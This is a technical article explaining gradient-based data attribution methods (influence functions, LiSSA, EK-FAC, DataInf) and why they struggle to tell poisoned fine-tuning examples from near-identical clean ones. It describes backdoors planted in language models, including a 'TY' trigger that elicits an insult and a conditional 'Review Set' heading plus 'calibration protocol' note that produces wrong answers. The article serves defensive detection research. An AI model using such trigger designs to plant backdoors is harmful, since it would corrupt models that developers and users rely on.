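# Gradient-based data attribution and the problem of telling poisoned training examples from similar clean ones

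## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Developers use it to debug models, to choose training data and to look for examples that someone has planted or corrupted. Many methods use gradients, which describe how each example pushes the model's parameters during training. Influence functions and DataInf combine these gradients with an estimate of how the training loss curves, while TracIn and LESS compare gradients without that correction. In some tests, all four have ranked poisoned examples little better than chance when the poisoned examples closely resembled clean ones, and researchers disagree about why.

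Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give a pair of examples that shows how hard it is to tell poisoned examples from similar clean ones. Both contain a question about which choice is the living thing, the choices "A: mug" and "B: gorilla", and an explanation that a mug is not a living thing. The clean example ends with the answer B, while the poisoned one adds a short note that a "calibration protocol" is active and ends with the answer A.

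Suppose a training set contains both examples, and the trained model now picks wrong answers when the note appears. A method that traces this fault should rank the second example, which is poisoned, well above the first. The subject matter does not distinguish them, because both are about mugs and gorillas. Neither does the explanation, which is word for word the same in both, although in the poisoned example it contradicts the answer that follows. The heading or the note alone is not enough to identify the poison either. Both prompts above open with the heading "Review Set", and Li and colleagues also wrote benign-trigger examples, which carry the note under the heading "Practice Set" and keep the correct answer. Only the combination of heading, note and wrong letter marks the poison, and the wrong letter is a single token (the word or piece of a word in which a language model reads and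 writes) at the end of a response several sentences long.

### Loss, gradient and LoRA

Training adjusts a model's parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the desired output. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model puts probability 0.9 on "B" and the training text has "B", the loss on that token is about 0.11. If the text has "A" and the model gave "A" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The loss on a whole example is usually an average over the tokens of the response, and the training loss is in turn an average over the examples. In the notation of Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, with parameters $\theta$ and training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it is

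$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A slope of 0.5 means that raising that parameter by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the loss by about 0.005. A basic training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope, so an example's gradient, with the sign reversed, shows how the example changes the model. This is useful for attribution because, if that change also makes a later output more likely, the example has helped produce the output, at least at that point in training.

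A full gradient has one number for every parameter in the model, so it is hard to store one for each example. Most tests with planted poison use fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A popular shortcut for fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns corrections to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-4 correction uses a 4,096-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-4,096 matrix. Together these contain 32,768 numbers, and the gradient covers only those.

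*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, applied rank-4 LoRA corrections to two matrices in each attention layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. It reports that the gradient takes 25.1 gigabytes to store when fine-tuning changes every parameter, and 8.0 megabytes with LoRA. The LoRA gradient leaves out the frozen weights, but fine-tuning did not change those.

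### Poison, backdoors and the query

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has planted or altered to make the model learn an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, the model has a backdoor. In 2025, Li and colleagues built a simple backdoor using 5,000 examples from Alpaca-cleaned, a public collection of instructions with responses. They altered 250 of the examples (5%) by putting the letters "TY" before the instruction and working the insult "You are stupid!" into the response. Three models fine-tuned on the mixture showed the planted behaviour on at least 99.2% of held-out prompts that contained the trigger. The same models never showed it when fine-tuned on clean data.

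The backdoor in the mug-and-gorilla experiment is conditional and harder to learn. The training set had 5,000 examples, of which 500 were poisoned and 500 were benign-trigger examples. Li and colleagues varied the wording of the headings and notes ("Review Set" might continue with Alpha, Beta, Gamma or Delta) to keep the model from relying on one fixed string. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of review-set questions with the note. It stayed about 94% accurate on review-set questions without the note and on practice-set questions with it, so it had largely learned to give the planted answer only when the review-set heading and the note appeared together.

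Attribution starts from a query, which is a test input together with the output to be explained. Here the query could be a new review-set question with the note, plus the model's wrong letter. The method scores every training example against the query and ranks them from most to least responsible. To do this it needs a behaviour measure, a single number that represents the behaviour. A common default is the loss on the whole response. Another choice is the logit of the answer letter, the raw score the model gives that letter before converting scores into probabilities.

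### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest way to say what "responsible" means is to imagine the example gone. Remove it, train again, and see how the behaviour changes. If $B(q;\theta)$ is the behaviour measure on query $q$ for the model trained on everything, and $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training on everything except the example $z$, then the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$B(q;\theta_{-z}) - B(q;\theta).$$

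Let $B$ be the logit of the wrong letter. A negative effect then means that removing $z$ from the training data lowers this logit, so $z$ contributed to the fault.

Computing this for every example takes one retraining per example, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out. For a set of 5,000 examples, at an hour per fine-tuning run, this would occupy one machine for about seven months. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) call it infeasible for the original training of a large language model, which involves billions of tokens.

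Measuring the leave-one-out effect takes a lot of computation, and the result is also noisy. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. That variation can easily hide the effect of one example in 5,000 unless the experimenter averages over several runs, which multiplies the computation further. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity to chance, along with a tendency to miss the effects of groups, among the reasons why researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target. The tendency to miss group effects matters for poisoned data. When 250 examples all teach the same insult, removing one leaves 249 that still teach it, so the measured effect of each may be close to zero even though together they taught the model the insult.

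Statisticians studied the effect of single observations long before language models existed. Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve in his 1968 thesis. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, explains that it measures, roughly, how much an estimate changes when an observation with a given value is added. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as the first derivative of an estimator. The 1973 survey includes a data set of ten differences in extra sleep between two drugs. Removing the largest value, 4.6, lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 but leaves the median at 1.3. In regression, Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is deleted. Refitting after each deletion would bring the total to $n+1$ regressions for $n$ observations, but a formula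 gives the effect of every deletion from the one full fit. Cook tried it on American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 fitted worst relative to its expected error, but deleting 1951 moved the fit most, so an influential observation need not be the one that fits worst. Neural networks in general have no such exact shortcut, but influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into modern machine learning in 2017, approximate the effect of deleting a training example.

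### Scoring a ranking

In most tests of attribution, researchers insert the poisoned examples themselves, so they know which examples should rank first and can grade a method's ranking against that. For example, a method might rank ten training examples, two of them poisoned, and place the poisoned ones second and fifth.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
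| Poisoned? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Precision so far | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Precision at k is the share of poisoned examples among the first k on the list. Here precision at 2 is 0.50 and precision at 5 is 0.40. The measure suits an auditor who has time to read only the top of the list, but it depends on where the auditor stops.

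AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the whole ranked list. Recall is the share of all poisoned examples found by a given rank. It rises to one half at rank 2, where precision is 0.50, and to one at rank 5, where precision is 0.40. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the ranks of the poisoned examples, which gives 0.45.

AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one. The list has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one poisoned and one clean example. The poisoned example in second place ranks above seven of the eight clean ones, and the other poisoned example ranks above five, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

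A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the share of poison. Its AUPRC depends on that share. Take 5,000 examples with 250 poisoned, which is 5%, and shuffle them. The first 100 will contain about 5 poisoned examples, the first 1,000 about 50. However far down one reads, precision stays near 0.05, so the curve is a flat line at height 0.05 running from recall 0 to recall 1, and the area under it is 0.05. (The exact average is 0.0515, because a lucky hit in the first few places counts for a lot. In a list of only ten the same luck lifts chance to 0.37, so the 0.45 above is less impressive than it looks.)

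The random rankings that Li and colleagues included as a baseline in 2026 had an AUPRC close to the fraction of bad examples. It was 0.105 where 10% of the examples were poisoned, and 0.198 in an image-classification test where 20% of the labels were wrong. Their AUROC was close to 0.5 in both cases (0.508 and 0.497). An AUPRC of 0.10 is therefore chance level when 10% of the examples are poisoned, but twice chance level when 5% are. Comparing figures between the 2025 and 2026 papers also requires care because Li and colleagues computed the area over only the top of the list in 2025.

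AUPRC and AUROC can give quite different impressions of the same ranking. If a method ranks the set of 5,000 with 475 clean examples first, then all 250 poisoned ones, then the remaining clean ones, each poisoned example ranks above 90% of the clean examples, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the AUPRC is only about 0.20, and an auditor who reads the first 475 examples finds no poisoned ones. AUROC shows much more clearly when a method systematically ranks poisoned examples below clean ones. With every poisoned example at the very bottom, AUROC falls from its chance level of 0.5 to 0, while AUPRC falls only from about 0.05 to about 0.025.

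### Two meanings of "similar"

Papers on this problem often say that clean and poisoned examples are similar, and they do not always mean the same thing.

Clean and poisoned examples are sometimes called similar because they come from the same source. Li and colleagues call the two groups in their "TY" experiment "highly similar" and give this as the reason why gradient-based methods did badly on it. All 5,000 examples come from one collection, but individual texts can have little in common. One clean example asks for the structure of an atom, and one poisoned example asks for a classification of apple, orange and pear. The shared source removes any general difference in subject or style between the two groups. Another test in the same paper had such a difference, because the 250 harmful examples came from a separate collection of dangerous requests and the clean ones from Alpaca-cleaned.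 Even in the "TY" experiment, the poisoned examples share the trigger and the insult, so a method could in principle find them by detecting either.

The mug and gorilla examples show a much closer kind of similarity. They are a matched pair, identical except for a few tokens. Because the rest of the question and explanation is the same in both, a method can tell them apart only by those tokens. Benign-trigger examples make the test harder still, since a method that only detects the trigger will rank them higher along with the poisoned examples.

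Matching can apply to the training set, the queries or both. Li and colleagues describe an exactly matched test set in which each of 500 held-out questions appears with and without the note under each of the two headings. In their training set, they used a looser control, balancing the wording of headings and notes across the groups. Sindlinger and colleagues match the queries, using pairs of test sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtract a training example's score for the wrong sentence from its score for the right one, which should largely cancel the effect of the words the two sentences share.

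## Influence functions and DataInf: estimating the inverse Hessian

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a training example without retraining the model. The estimate is based on how fast the trained parameters would change if the example were given slightly more weight in the training loss. Calculating that rate requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A language model's Hessian is too large to invert exactly, so every practical version of the method approximates the inverse, and DataInf is one of the approximations that need the least compute.

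### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the training loss $R(\theta)$. They then give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ therefore counts $z$ twice, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it.

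At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The next step is to differentiate this with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term becomes the Hessian $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move. The second becomes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ plus a piece still multiplied by $\epsilon$, which vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. What remains is

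$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This gives the movement of the parameters. To get the movement of a behaviour measure $B$ on a query $q$, the chain rule multiplies by the gradient of $B$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = -\nabla B(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

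Putting $\epsilon = -1/n$ turns this into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$B(q;\theta_{-z}) - B(q;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

We can check the formula on Hampel's ten sleep differences, which have a mean of 1.58. The mean is the value $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$. The gradient for an observation $x$ is $\theta - x$, and the Hessian is 1. For the largest value, 4.6, the formula predicts that removal shifts the mean by $(1.58-4.6)/10 = -0.302$. Removing it actually changes the mean to 1.244, a shift of $-0.336$. The estimate is 10% too small because removing one observation in ten is not a small change. For a mean, the estimate is always too small by a fraction $1/n$ of the true shift, which would be negligible with 5,000 observations.

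The sign of a score is easy to misread because it depends on $B$ and on how the score is defined. If $B$ is the loss on the query's output, a negative influence means that more weight on $z$ makes the output more likely, so poisoned examples should have the most negative scores. If $B$ is the logit of the wrong letter, they should have the most positive scores. Sindlinger and colleagues define the score by removal instead of upweighting, which flips the sign, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also omits the minus sign from the formula. Misreading the sign would put all the poisoned examples at the bottom of an otherwise perfect ranking.

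Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be a dot product of two gradients, which is large when the training example and the query push the parameters in the same direction. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature $h$, the inverse Hessian multiplies by $1/h$, so directions in which the loss curves steeply count for less. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points. If many of them keep the parameters from moving in some direction, one example can't move them far that way. They demonstrate this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. As a result, every training seven appears to help with a test seven when the inverse Hessian is left out, but many turn out to be harmful when it is included.

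### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, since otherwise the gradient in the first step is not zero. It also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, which Koh and Liang guarantee by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, so that it curves upwards in every direction. Fine-tuned language models generally meet neither condition. Developers often stop training before it converges. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a network with more parameters than the data can determine may have many equally good minima. Along a direction that leaves the loss unchanged, the curvature is zero and $1/h$ does not exist. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can be negative.

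The usual repair is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. Each curvature $h$ becomes $h + \lambda$, so a flat direction gets a weight of $1/\lambda$ instead of infinity. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small image classifier whose Hessian did not meet the convexity condition even after 500,000 training steps. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small $\lambda$ may not guarantee an inverse, while a large one makes the inverse resemble the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ can also fail to make a negative curvature positive. With $h = -0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the sum is $-0.2$, so the inverse exists but reverses the sign of any component in that direction.

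Most recent work avoids negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The loss is a curved function of the model's outputs, which are themselves a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first kind of curvature and drops the second by treating the network as linear around its current parameters. The dropped part, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the indefinite residual term, is the part that can be negative. The remaining matrix $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$.

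The substitution also changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues show that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact derivative of the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the parameters change when one lowers the loss on $z$ while penalizing changes to the model's outputs on the training data and movement of the parameters. This response function makes sense for a network that has not converged, but it describes a small adjustment to the trained model rather than retraining without $z$.

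For language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. To compute it, one samples outputs from the model on the training inputs and averages the products $gg^\top$ of the resulting gradients. A common shortcut uses the training answers instead of sampled ones, but Grosse and colleagues warn that this "empirical" Fisher matrix has different and less favourable properties. For example, suppose a model has a single logit for choosing between A and B, and gives B a probability of 0.9. The true curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever answer the training text contains. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the text has B and 0.81 if it has A. Weighting these by the model's probabilities gives 0.09 again, but the empirical version uses only the value for the answer in the text, so it is nine times too small when that answer is B, which the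 model expects, and nine times too large when it is A.

### Approximating the inverse

Even $G$ is too large to write out in full. The rank-4 LoRA corrections to Llama-2-7B from the previous section have about 2.1 million parameters, so $G$ has about 4.4 trillion entries and would take up 17.6 terabytes at four bytes each. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters.

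Computing the score requires only the product $s = H^{-1}\nabla B(q)$, a vector with as many entries as one gradient, rather than the whole inverse. We compute $s$ once for each query, then take its dot product with each training gradient. Although $H$ is too large to store, multiplying it by a vector takes about as much computation as computing a gradient.

Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, finds $s$ by minimising $\frac12 t^\top H t - t^\top \nabla B(q)$, whose minimum is at $t = H^{-1}\nabla B(q)$. With exact arithmetic it would finish in at most $p$ steps, and far fewer usually give a good answer. Its only approximation comes from stopping early. However, every step needs a pass over the full training set, which Grosse and colleagues give as the reason researchers seldom use it for neural networks.

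LiSSA (the linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm) works from small random batches instead. It rests on a series that is easiest to see with a single number. For $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

With $h = 0.5$ the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. For matrices the same sum comes from repeating

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0 = v,$$

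where $v$ is the query gradient, $\tilde G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from the current batch, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor small enough to keep the series from blowing up. After many steps $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. These updates are the same as those of stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic problem, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows.

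LiSSA truncates the series, and where the curvature is low, the discarded terms make up most of the answer. With $h = 0.01$, the correct result is 100, but ten steps reach only 10.5. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, estimated the largest and average eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix for several open models to work out how many steps they need. With damping of 5, they recommend about 1,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. They also prove that convergence requires a large enough batch as well as a small step size. The minimum batch is only 50 tokens for Llama-1 and 200 for Mistral 7B.

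EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) takes another route and simplifies the matrix until an exact inverse is cheap. It starts from K-FAC, the version without the eigenvalue correction. K-FAC first treats the layers as unrelated, which cuts $G$ down to one block per layer. Then it uses the fact that, for a single token, a weight matrix's gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations $a$ coming into the layer and the error signal $e$ coming back from its output. The exact block is an average over both together. K-FAC averages them separately and combines the results with a Kronecker product ($\otimes$), which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other:

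$$G_l \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[ee^\top].$$

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the exact block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million each. Inverting the factors is enough to invert their product, and the result can be reused for every later query.

K-FAC ignores any connection between activations and errors. Suppose an activation and an error signal both equal 1 on the same tenth of the tokens and 0 elsewhere. The true average of their squared product is 0.1, but K-FAC gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. EK-FAC partly corrects this error by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors, the directions in which it measures curvature, and measuring the curvature along each one again. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on these fitted curvatures, but their derivation assumes that the directions are exactly right.

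Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, using only the multilayer-perceptron layers and not attention. The method is still used regularly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses a damped version to study how language models learn grammar, and *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses plain K-FAC, also without the attention layers. Hong (2025) found in *Better Hessians Matter* that more faithful approximations gave better influence scores in a controlled classification setting, so the effort may be worthwhile.

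### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, wanted a method for LoRA fine-tuning that needs neither repeated steps nor eigenvectors. They argued that EK-FAC does not carry over easily to LoRA because it depends on the form of the gradient. (Each thin LoRA matrix is itself a linear map, so its gradient for one token does have the required form.)

They treat layers separately, as K-FAC does, and use the empirical Fisher matrix. Write $g_{l,i}$ for the part of training example $i$'s gradient that belongs to layer $l$, and $v_l$ for the same part of the query gradient, averaged if there are several queries. The matrix to invert is an average of $n$ simple matrices, one per example. DataInf inverts each of them and averages afterwards:

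$$\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(g_{l,i}g_{l,i}^\top + \lambda_l I\right)\right)^{-1} \approx \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(g_{l,i}g_{l,i}^\top + \lambda_l I\right)^{-1}.$$

The matrices on the right are easy to invert because each has curvature in only one direction, that of its own gradient. Along this direction the eigenvalue is $\lambda_l + \lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2$, and in every other direction it is $\lambda_l$. The Sherman-Morrison formula writes the inverse directly:

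$$\left(g_{l,i}g_{l,i}^\top + \lambda_l I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda_l}\left(I - \frac{g_{l,i}g_{l,i}^\top}{\lambda_l + \lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2}\right).$$

Multiplying by the query gradient on one side and the gradient of training example $k$ on the other, and adding up the layers, gives the final score:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{DataInf}}(z_k) = \sum_l \frac{1}{\lambda_l}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{v_l^\top g_{l,i}}{\lambda_l + \lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2}\; g_{l,i}^\top g_{l,k} \;-\; v_l^\top g_{l,k}\right).$$

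Every quantity in this formula is a dot product of gradients. The last term is the dot product of the query's gradient and the gradient of training example $k$. The sum before it is a correction that grows when the query and example $k$ both resemble many of the other training examples.

DataInf makes one pass over the training gradients to build a corrected query vector for each layer, then takes dot products. For a layer with $d_l$ parameters, this takes on the order of $nd_l$ operations and memory for $d_l$ numbers. The exact calculation takes about $nd_l^2 + d_l^3$ operations and memory for $d_l^2$ numbers. With 5,000 examples and a LoRA correction of 32,768 parameters, the exact calculation needs roughly 250,000 times as many operations. DataInf still has to store the per-example gradients or recompute them for each new query, which *LoRIF* (2026) identifies as a separate bottleneck.

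### What the swap loses

Averaging numbers and then inverting the result usually gives a different answer from inverting each number first and then averaging. For 1 and 4, the first method gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.625. The gap becomes very large when one of the numbers is close to zero, which is normal when damping is small.

If two training examples have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the average of their outer products has diagonal $(0.5, 2)$. Damping of 0.1 changes this to $(0.6, 2.1)$, so the exact inverse has diagonal $(1.67, 0.48)$. DataInf instead inverts each damped outer product and then averages the inverses. The damped outer products have diagonals $(1.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 4.1)$, so their inverses have diagonals $(0.91, 10)$ and $(10, 0.24)$, which average to $(5.45, 5.12)$. The exact inverse therefore weights the first direction 3.5 times as heavily as the second, and DataInf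 only 1.06 times. For a query gradient of $(1,1)$, this reverses the ranking of the two examples. The exact inverse gives them influence scores of magnitude 1.67 and 0.95, while DataInf gives them 5.45 and 10.24.

| Method | Weights of the two directions | Score of $(1,0)$ | Score of $(0,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact damped inverse | 1.67, 0.48 | −1.67 | −0.95 |
| DataInf | 5.45, 5.12 | −5.45 | −10.24 |
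| Plain dot product | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |

The exact inverse ranks the first example as more influential, while DataInf and the plain dot product both rank the second higher. Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda_l$ to a tenth of the average diagonal entry, which would be 0.125 here, so the damping used is not unusually small.

The cause is the value 10, or $1/\lambda$, which each example contributes in every direction where its own gradient is zero. In a layer with thousands of parameters, most examples have almost no gradient in most directions, so this value dominates the average. The Sherman-Morrison formula also limits the total correction: measured as fractions of $1/\lambda_l$, DataInf's reductions over all directions in a layer add up to less than one. DataInf could reduce one direction by almost 100%, or ten directions by almost 10% each. The approximation is exact when all the gradients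 lie along one line and have the same length, because the matrices are then identical and averaging their inverses gives the same result as inverting their average. DataInf can therefore remove most of a component that nearly all training examples share, but it barely reduces one that only a minority share.

Poisoned examples are usually such a minority. Suppose a layer has 32,768 parameters and 5,000 training gradients of length 1. Of these, 250 are poisoned and all point the same way, while each clean gradient is perpendicular to all the others. With the damping rule above, the exact inverse gives the poisoned direction a weight of 20 and each clean direction a weight of about 4,900. DataInf gives them weights of about 311,000 and 328,000, a difference of 5%. If a query's gradient had equal components along the poisoned direction and one clean direction, the exact inverse would rank that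 clean example far above every poisoned one.

That is a reasonable estimate of leave-one-out effects, which are close to zero for examples with many near-copies, but it is misleading when the goal is to find poisoned examples. DataInf's loss of curvature information therefore makes its estimate less accurate, but doesn't necessarily make poisoned examples harder to find.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, if the gradient entries and the damping stay within bounds, the error of the swap grows no faster than $d_l^2$. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA, which keeps $d_l$ small. The bound is very loose, and they concede that it may be pessimistic. The last step of their proof has $\lambda_l^3$ in the denominator, and for the two-gradient example it allows an error of about 63,000, when the actual error is 4.65. That error could never have exceeded 10, because both inverses lie between zero and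 $I/\lambda$ however many parameters the layer has. The bound is therefore of little use for judging how well DataInf works, for small layers or large ones.

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) measured the error on artificial matrices made from random vectors. As the matrices grew, DataInf's estimates moved far from the correct inverses, and LiSSA converged only in limited circumstances, for instance with many vectors. The paper's own method, which refines an estimate of the inverse by repeated matrix multiplication, stayed accurate. To reduce the computation for LoRA, it assumes that the columns of each gradient matrix are independent and follow the same distribution. The test probably understates how well DataInf would rank examples. When the random vectors far outnumber the dimensions, their average outer product is close to the identity, so the correct inverse and DataInf's version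 differ mainly by a constant factor, which does not change the order of the scores.

### DataInf in its authors' tests

Kwon and colleagues first compared DataInf with the exact damped formula on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on four two-way classification tasks after flipping 20% of the training labels. On one of these, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones at LoRA rank 1, which leaves well over half of the variation in the exact scores unexplained. The plain dot product reached 0.50 and LiSSA with ten steps reached 0.45. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4.

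The second test was to find the flipped labels. DataInf did about as well as the exact formula and sometimes better, so success did not depend on matching the exact score closely. DataInf was also much faster, taking 13 seconds for 4,500 training examples from a question-matching task, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (over three hours) for the exact calculation.

The third test used Llama-2-13B-chat fine-tuned on datasets of ten kinds of task, with 90 training examples of each kind, and checked whether training examples of the same kind as the query ranked first. On arithmetic word problems without worked reasoning, DataInf had an AUROC of 1.000 and the plain dot product 0.770. On sentence transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, they scored 1.000 and 0.999. Word problems of one kind share a template that the others lack, so a method can score well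 by recognising templates. A poisoned example and its matched clean twin would count as the same kind, so this test doesn't measure whether a method can tell them apart.

The gap on the word problems is surprising if DataInf hardly uses curvature. DataInf's remaining correction may explain the gap, because word problems are similar and the correction can remove a component they all share. The factor $1/\lambda_l$, which differs between layers, may also contribute. It gives more weight to layers with small gradients, which the plain dot product almost ignores. Kwon and colleagues do not separate these two effects.

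### Does damping turn the inverse into a scaled identity?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, present a theorem that would make most of this effort pointless. It concerns Hessians of low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few of the $n$ possible directions ($n$ here is the number of parameters). For these, the theorem puts the damped inverse close to a multiple of the identity:

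$$\left\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1} - \frac{1}{\lambda} I \right\rVert \approx \frac{\lVert H\rVert}{\lambda^2}.$$

If the inverse Hessian is a multiple of the identity, it rescales all scores equally, so influence functions rank training examples exactly as the plain dot product of gradients does. Li and colleagues expect this for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They suggest that some earlier successes, including DataInf's on word problems, came from matching gradients rather than from a precise inverse.

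The proof expands $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ as $\frac1\lambda\left(I - \frac{H}{\lambda} + \frac{H^2}{\lambda^2} - \dots\right)$ and keeps the first two terms. This series converges only if every eigenvalue of $H$ is smaller than $\lambda$ in size, which low rank does not ensure. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a rank-one matrix whose non-zero eigenvalue is 1,000 violates the condition, while a full-rank matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0.001 satisfies it. At the same damping, the identity approximation gives every direction a weight of 10, but the correct weight for a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ is $1/(\mu + 0.1)$.

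| Curvature $h$ | Correct weight $1/(h+0.1)$ | Actual error of using 10 | Error by the theorem, $h/0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.90 | 1,000 |

The theorem holds in the first two rows, where the curvature is well below the damping. At a curvature of 10, the identity gives a weight about 100 times too large.

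Low rank guarantees that most directions have zero curvature, and the weight in those directions is exactly $1/\lambda$. But they do not affect the scores when the matrix is an average of training gradients' outer products, as in DataInf. In that case, no training gradient has any component in a zero-curvature direction, so the direction contributes nothing to any dot product with a training gradient. Every direction that does contribute has some curvature, and whether the identity is a good substitute depends entirely on how that curvature compares with the damping.

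The damping rule guarantees that the condition for the series fails in every layer. Li and colleagues took their damping from Grosse and colleagues, as did Kwon and colleagues, who give it as a tenth of the average diagonal entry. A matrix's average diagonal entry equals its average eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the average, so it is at least ten times the damping. Low rank makes the failure worse, because the same total curvature is spread over fewer directions.

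Li and colleagues support the theorem with pictures of simulated matrices of 128, 512 and 2,048 rows, damped by 0.1, whose inverses look more like the identity as the matrices grow. But a direction of high curvature can be hard to see in a picture of the entries. For example, a 2,048-row matrix might have a curvature of 1,000 along the direction in which all parameters change equally, and none in the directions perpendicular to it. With the same damping, its inverse has about 10 in every diagonal entry and about −0.005 everywhere else, which looks like a scaled identity. Yet it multiplies vectors in the curved direction by about 0.001, ten thousand times less than vectors in the perpendicular directions.

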